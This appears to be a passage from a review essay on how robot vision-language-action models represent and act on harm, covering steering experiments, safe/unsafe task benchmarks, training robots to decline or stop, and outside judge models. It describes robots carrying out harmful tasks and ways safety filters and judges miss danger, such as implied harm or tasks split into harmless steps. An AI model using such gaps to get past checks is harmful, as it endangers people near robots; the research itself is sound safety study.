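The most suggestive result is that further training changed how π0.5 represents instructions. Before the model trained on these tasks, its representations of instructions were grouped by the object named. Afterwards, the middle layers grouped them by scene. This would be expected if the model had learned to infer the task from the scene, but Jiang and colleagues say they have not established a cause. Researchers could look for one by removing the scene information from those layers and checking whether the robot then reached for the named object.

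### Concepts that do steer movement

Some inherited concepts do affect how a robot moves. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for neurons connected with words such as "fast" and "up". They used the part of each layer that processes tokens separately, whose output for an input x is a sum over neurons:

output = Σᵢ mᵢ(x) · vᵢ

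Here mᵢ(x) measures how active neuron i is, and vᵢ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the activations. Comparing vᵢ with the model's list of tokens shows which words the neuron makes more likely. Häon and colleagues examined ten neurons per layer in π0 and in its parent model, PaliGemma. Recognisable themes, such as computer mice and keyboards, were about as common after robot training as before.

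They then set chosen neurons to a fixed level of activity while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. Activating neurons for "fast" made the gripper move 27.7% further on average than activating neurons for "slow". The effect ranged from slightly negative to 1.4 standard deviations, depending on the number of neurons and the level of activity. Activating neurons for "up" only in early layers had almost no effect, but activating them only in late layers worked nearly as well as activating them throughout the model.

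The results on a real arm were more mixed. The researchers trained π0-FAST on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without mentioning either in the instructions. Activating neurons for "low" gave the lowest movements and activating those for "slow" gave the slowest, but "high" and "fast" made no clear difference. Each comparison used ten runs. The speeds are for movements the model proposed, because the arm carried out only the unsteered ones. Adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction had less effect than activating the neurons. The concepts were evidently connected to movement, but the words did not activate them strongly enough to use that connection fully.

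Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that steering had a smaller effect in OpenVLA and harmed task success more. At low and medium strengths, steering hardly changed the arm's average height or speed on LIBERO. At high strength, it cut average task success from 71% to 27% when it targeted height and to about 2% when it targeted speed. On a different set of simulated tasks, strong steering raised the average speed from 16.9 to 25.2 centimetres per second, but success fell from 40% to 15%.

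Babu and colleagues then adjusted the strength continually during each movement. This kept success at or near its normal level, but the average height and speed also stayed close to normal. These neurons can influence movement, but they don't give direct control over its height or speed.

Other researchers have obtained much stronger control by fitting directions to the robot's own behaviour. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a linear probe to predict a feature of the movement, w·x + b, from an activation x. If the prediction fell below the desired minimum m, they made the smallest change to x that would raise it to m:

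x′ = x + (m − w·x − b) · w / ‖w‖²

They used this method on a real arm controlled by π0.5. When the robot could put either a banana or a metal fork in a blender, it chose the banana in 52% of 50 unsteered runs and in all 50 steered ones. Asking for the safe choice in the instruction did not help, as the robot then chose the banana in 40% of runs. When the task was to pick up a mug of coffee, the robot used the handle instead of the rim in 14% of unsteered runs and 74% of steered ones. Activating individual neurons, as Häon and colleagues had done, led the robot to choose the banana in 64% of runs and the handle in 38%.

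This is strong evidence that some directions inside π0.5 affect which object it picks up. But Buurmeijer and colleagues found the directions by comparing the robot's own unsteered runs. The blender direction might represent bananas, or only the movement that reaches the banana. It doesn't have to be a concept learned from text, and nothing suggests that it represents safety. The unsteered robot chose the safe object about half the time, even though the vision-language model it was built from may well have encoded that forks don't belong in blenders.

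### The same movement with and without danger

A robot may fail to cause harm only because it lacks the skill to do the task. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each unsafe task with a safe one that needs much the same movement. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stove in the unsafe one. If it can do the first but doesn't do the second, lack of skill probably isn't the reason.

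They trained four models on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks and tested them on ten such pairs. They recorded three stages, each of which counts only if the robot has reached the one before:

- *Attempt*: the gripper comes within ten centimetres of the relevant object.
- *Commit*: the gripper or the object reaches a position from which completion is imminent, such as just in front of a socket. A firm grasp isn't necessary.
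- *Success*: the simulator registers the task as complete. In the unsafe version, this means the harm has happened.

The table gives the average percentage of trials that reached each stage at the end of training, with the safe version first and the unsafe version second.

| Model | Attempt | Commit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 54 / 43 | 14 / 13 | 7 / 6 |
| VLA-Adapter | 73 / 70 | 53 / 44 | 25 / 22 |
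| NORA | 82 / 69 | 68 / 50 | 28 / 23 |
| π0 | 86 / 80 | 66 / 61 | 36 / 33 |

Models that were better at the safe tasks completed the unsafe ones more often. Each model also completed more of the unsafe tasks as it got better at the safe ones during training, even though its training included no unsafe instructions.

The commit stage matters because a robot can carry out nearly all of a dangerous action and then fail at the end. When the task was to push something into a power outlet, NORA reached the commit stage in 62% of trials and VLA-Adapter in 46%, but NORA succeeded slightly less often (34% against 36%), so success rates alone would make it look slightly safer.

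Most models did somewhat worse on the unsafe versions. These versions combine objects in ways that were missing from training, and Chen and colleagues think this unfamiliarity is a likelier explanation than caution. The uneven pattern across tasks supports them. In relative terms, π0's commit rate fell most in a task that involved heating an egg in a microwave, from 35% in safe trials to 11% in unsafe ones, but an egg may also be awkward to hold. With the power outlet, π0 committed slightly more often in the unsafe version, at 80% against 78%.

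The results were similar on a real arm. Chen and colleagues ran π0 on five groups of tasks, with 100 trials for each instruction. They used an unlit cigarette, a disconnected power strip, and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. The robot completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. In the group that involved handing something to the mannequin, the figures were 89% and 82%.

### When only the reason is harmful

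In these tasks, the danger comes from the objects and what the robot does with them. An ordinary act can also be harmful because of its purpose. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) took five kitchen tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl, and added a harmful reason, such as making a dog sick. They worded each reason in three ways, with the harm implied, stated as a fact or announced bluntly, and compared these versions with a harmless reason of similar length.

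π0.5 completed the task in 97.1% of runs with a harmless reason and in 95.4%, 96.6% and 95.4% with the three kinds of harmful reason. Each figure comes from 175 runs, so the differences amount to three runs at most. The robot moved in the same way whatever the purpose was.

OpenVLA-OFT, by comparison, completed none of the tasks that came with a reason, whether the reason was harmful or harmless. It completed the plain task in 19 of 20 runs, but it had trained on a single fixed instruction for each task and could not cope with an extra sentence, so its failures with harmful reasons are not evidence that it was safe.

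Karne and Balaji also tested whether the models internally distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones. They trained a new probe for each robot model and for each model it came from, using bluntly harmful and harmless instructions. They then tested each probe on a task left out of training. Their score is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original language and vision-language models scored 0.99 or 1.00 at every level of explicitness. The table shows how much the score fell between the vision-language model and the robot model.

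| Robot model | Harm implied | Harm stated | Harm announced bluntly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| π0.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Robot training therefore made harmful instructions harder to tell from harmless ones, especially when they only implied the harm. This is some of the most direct evidence of what robot training does to a concept behind refusals, but it doesn't show what the models lost. A classifier that only checked which words an instruction contained scored between 0.97 and 1.00, so the probes on the original models may have relied on vocabulary. The fall in scores could therefore mean that vocabulary, not harm, became harder to read. Information may also have survived in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Both robot models were last trained on LIBERO, so the loss may come partly from training on a few kitchen tasks.

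Screening the instructions with text filters did not remove the need for the robot itself to recognise harm. The filters caught most of the blunt requests but few of those that implied the harm, although people recognised the harmful purpose in 82% of the implied requests.

### Robots that always move

A robot's most basic way to decline is to stay still. To test whether robot models do this, Jang and colleagues gave six trained models an empty instruction from 200 starting positions. All six moved the arm every time. Five completed one of the kitchen tasks, at rates from 30.5% of trials for FastWAM to 94.0% for π0.5. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed a task, but its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of 200 trials.

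The two versions of GR00T also moved every time they were given an impossible request ("eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red"), and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of trials. In the shared kitchen, the instruction determined which task the robot performed but not whether it performed one.

This also follows from the training data. Demonstrations pair every instruction with a movement and end when the task is complete, and some developers remove the moments when the robot is stationary. The models therefore had no training examples in which doing nothing was correct.

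Jang and colleagues put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction, and none of the six models stayed still. The added sentence did affect the robot's movement, but not as intended. It led three of the models to complete more tasks that nobody had asked for, and it cut SmolVLA's success with proper instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%.

### What a completed harmful task can show

It is tempting to conclude from such results that robot models don't recognise harm. Let H mean that a model represents the harm in a task, and C that it completes the task. Observing C multiplies the odds of H by

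P(C | H) / P(C | not H)

A model that has never learned to decline would probably complete a harmful task whether or not it recognised the harm. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so completing the task is almost no evidence about whether the model recognised the harm. The robot is just as dangerous either way, but a probe is better evidence of what it represents than its movements are.

A failure to complete the task is just as hard to interpret, as OpenVLA-OFT's inability to handle a second sentence shows.

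A robot might also show that it recognizes a danger by slowing down or hesitating, for instance near a socket. But nothing in imitation training connects harm with hesitation, so the absence of hesitation is also weak evidence that the robot doesn't recognize the danger. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on movements may suppress or bypass what a model knows about danger. They point out that a vision-language model used as a judge could identify many of the same hazards, but that judge was a separate model, so its success doesn't show what knowledge the robot models had kept.

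A robot model's behaviour becomes informative about what it represents once the model has a way to decline to act. Researchers could teach a model to back away from electrical hazards and then test it on chemical ones. If it backed away from those too, and more often than a model whose backbone had never trained on text, it would be drawing on a concept of danger inherited from text. If it backed away only from the hazards it had practised with, it might have learned just a list of those hazards.

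### Teaching a way to decline

Chen and colleagues taught robots to decline unsafe instructions by generating demonstrations in which the robot receives such an instruction, approaches the object and returns to its resting position before the commit stage. They mixed these in equal numbers with the safe demonstrations. For π0, success on unsafe tasks fell from 33% to 4% and commitment from 61% to 6%, while success on safe tasks stayed at 36%. VLA-Adapter's success on unsafe tasks fell from 22% to 1%. On the real arm, the share of unsafe tasks that π0 completed fell from 39.6% to 0.4%.

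A robot model can learn to decline unsafe instructions without becoming worse at its job. These results don't show that it recognises danger, because it could have produced them by learning which instructions call for backing away. Most of the remaining failures in simulation were in pairs where the safe and unsafe versions look alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method becomes unreliable when safety depends on the role an object plays in the scene. The real arm never completed the unsafe handover in 100 trials, but it had only one unsafe instruction of that kind to learn.

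Jang and colleagues' attempt shows more clearly how narrow such learning can be. They retrained GR00T with 15% of the instructions replaced by empty, neutral or meaningless ones, for which the correct response was to hold still. In 1,800 trials with such inputs, three retrained versions never completed a task and hardly ever touched anything, although in two of them the arm often drifted by five centimetres or more. The training also prevented contact when the robot was given neutral sentences it had not been trained on. But when an instruction named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, all three versions moved every time and completed some task in 66–70% of trials, no less often than before retraining. They had learned to recognise non-instructions but not impossible tasks. A model could learn to recognise dangerous instructions in the same superficial way.

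A robot that reliably declines to start a task may not stop partway through it. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to suppress a particular task, then let the original model begin it before handing control to the trained ones. Some trained models never turned on a stove from the usual starting position, but did so in nearly all trials when they took over early and in every trial when they took over midway. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

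Liu and colleagues' own method teaches the model to hold still and keep its gripper unchanged at every point in demonstrations of the forbidden task. After a handover, the robot completed the forbidden task in an average of only 1.3% of trials, compared with 99.7% for the original model, and it dropped nothing. It also kept most of its other skills, completing 93% to 97% of permitted tasks in the two groups for which the researchers report this separately.

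This solves a problem, because stopping safely has to be practiced separately. But a developer has to name the forbidden task in advance, and the tasks were ordinary ones, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. The model learned what to do when a particular task is forbidden, but something else still has to determine which tasks to forbid.

### A planner above a controller

That decision can come from a separate model that works in words. Li and colleagues' survey of robot safety describes an earlier family of systems in which a language model plans and other software carries out the plan. SayCan used the language model as a high-level planner, and Code as Policies used it to write programs for the robot. GR00T also has two parts, but its vision-language module passes activations to the action network instead of a written plan, so there is no text in which it could refuse.

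A planner that writes its plans is much closer to the text model that learned to refuse. It can decline by writing a refusal or by sending the controller nothing. A person or a filter can also read the plan before the robot moves. In a single end-to-end model, the concept of harm has to influence joint movements directly, and robot training does little to create that link.

In *HazardArena*, Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-32B as an outside judge of a robot's actions. They gave it the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned action, and the robot held still if the judge classified the next step as dangerous. The judge caught every unsafe task that involved electricity, fire or privacy, and 93% of those that could injure someone. It caught none of those that would destroy property, such as throwing valuables in the bin. It also stopped 33% of the safe tasks in the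 fire category.

The system detected danger mostly from the words. Given only the instruction, it caught 92% of unsafe tasks but also stopped 25% of safe ones. With the image added, it caught 83% of unsafe tasks and stopped 14% of safe ones. Given only the image, it caught 24% of unsafe tasks. This pattern fits the finding that vision-language models refuse harmful pictures less reliably than harmful text. A planner would share this weakness, so it might miss a visible hazard that nobody has mentioned.

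Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark (2025) tests this kind of judgment. Karne and Balaji note that the model has to judge whether described robot scenarios are safe but doesn't have to carry them out. A good score would be encouraging for a planner but would provide little evidence about the controller below it.

A planner's decision protects people only if the controller carries it out. Suppose a planner identifies the bottle on the table as bleach and instructs the controller to pick up the juice instead. If the controller has learned to infer its task from the scene, as the models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment had, it may pick up the bleach anyway. Sending no instruction wouldn't be enough to keep the robot still either, since all six of Jang and colleagues' models moved without one. The system would need a separate switch that blocks movement unless the planner has approved it.

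Jang and colleagues tested a simpler automatic switch. Before the robot moves, the switch compares the movement the model proposes for the instruction with the one it proposes for an empty instruction, and holds the arm still if the two are nearly the same. With five of the six models, it stopped at least 96% of movements in response to empty, neutral or meaningless instructions and wrongly blocked at most 5% of proper instructions. With π0.5, it let through a third of the meaningless instructions and blocked 22% of the proper ones. The switch detects only whether an instruction changes the proposed movement, so it would let through a clear request to do harm.

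The judge in *HazardArena* can also intervene too late. It took about three seconds per decision, so Chen and colleagues consulted it once at the start and then roughly every 20 steps. If a danger appears between checks, the robot may already be carrying something when it is told to stop. The stop command can also open the gripper, which is reasonable when the gripper is empty but not when it is holding a knife above someone.

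Splitting a task into steps could create another gap between what a robot model represents and what it does. "Pick up the cup" and "give the cup to the child" are both harmless instructions, and a controller that receives them one at a time cannot tell from the words that the cup contains bleach. Avoiding the harm then depends on whether the planner noticed the bleach.

Splitting the work between a planner and a controller therefore puts the decision where text training is most likely to help, but the controller must still follow instructions and be able to stop. A fair comparison would test this arrangement and a single end-to-end model on the same pairs of safe and unsafe tasks, and record separately whether the planner detected the danger, whether it issued the right instruction, and whether the robot carried it out.
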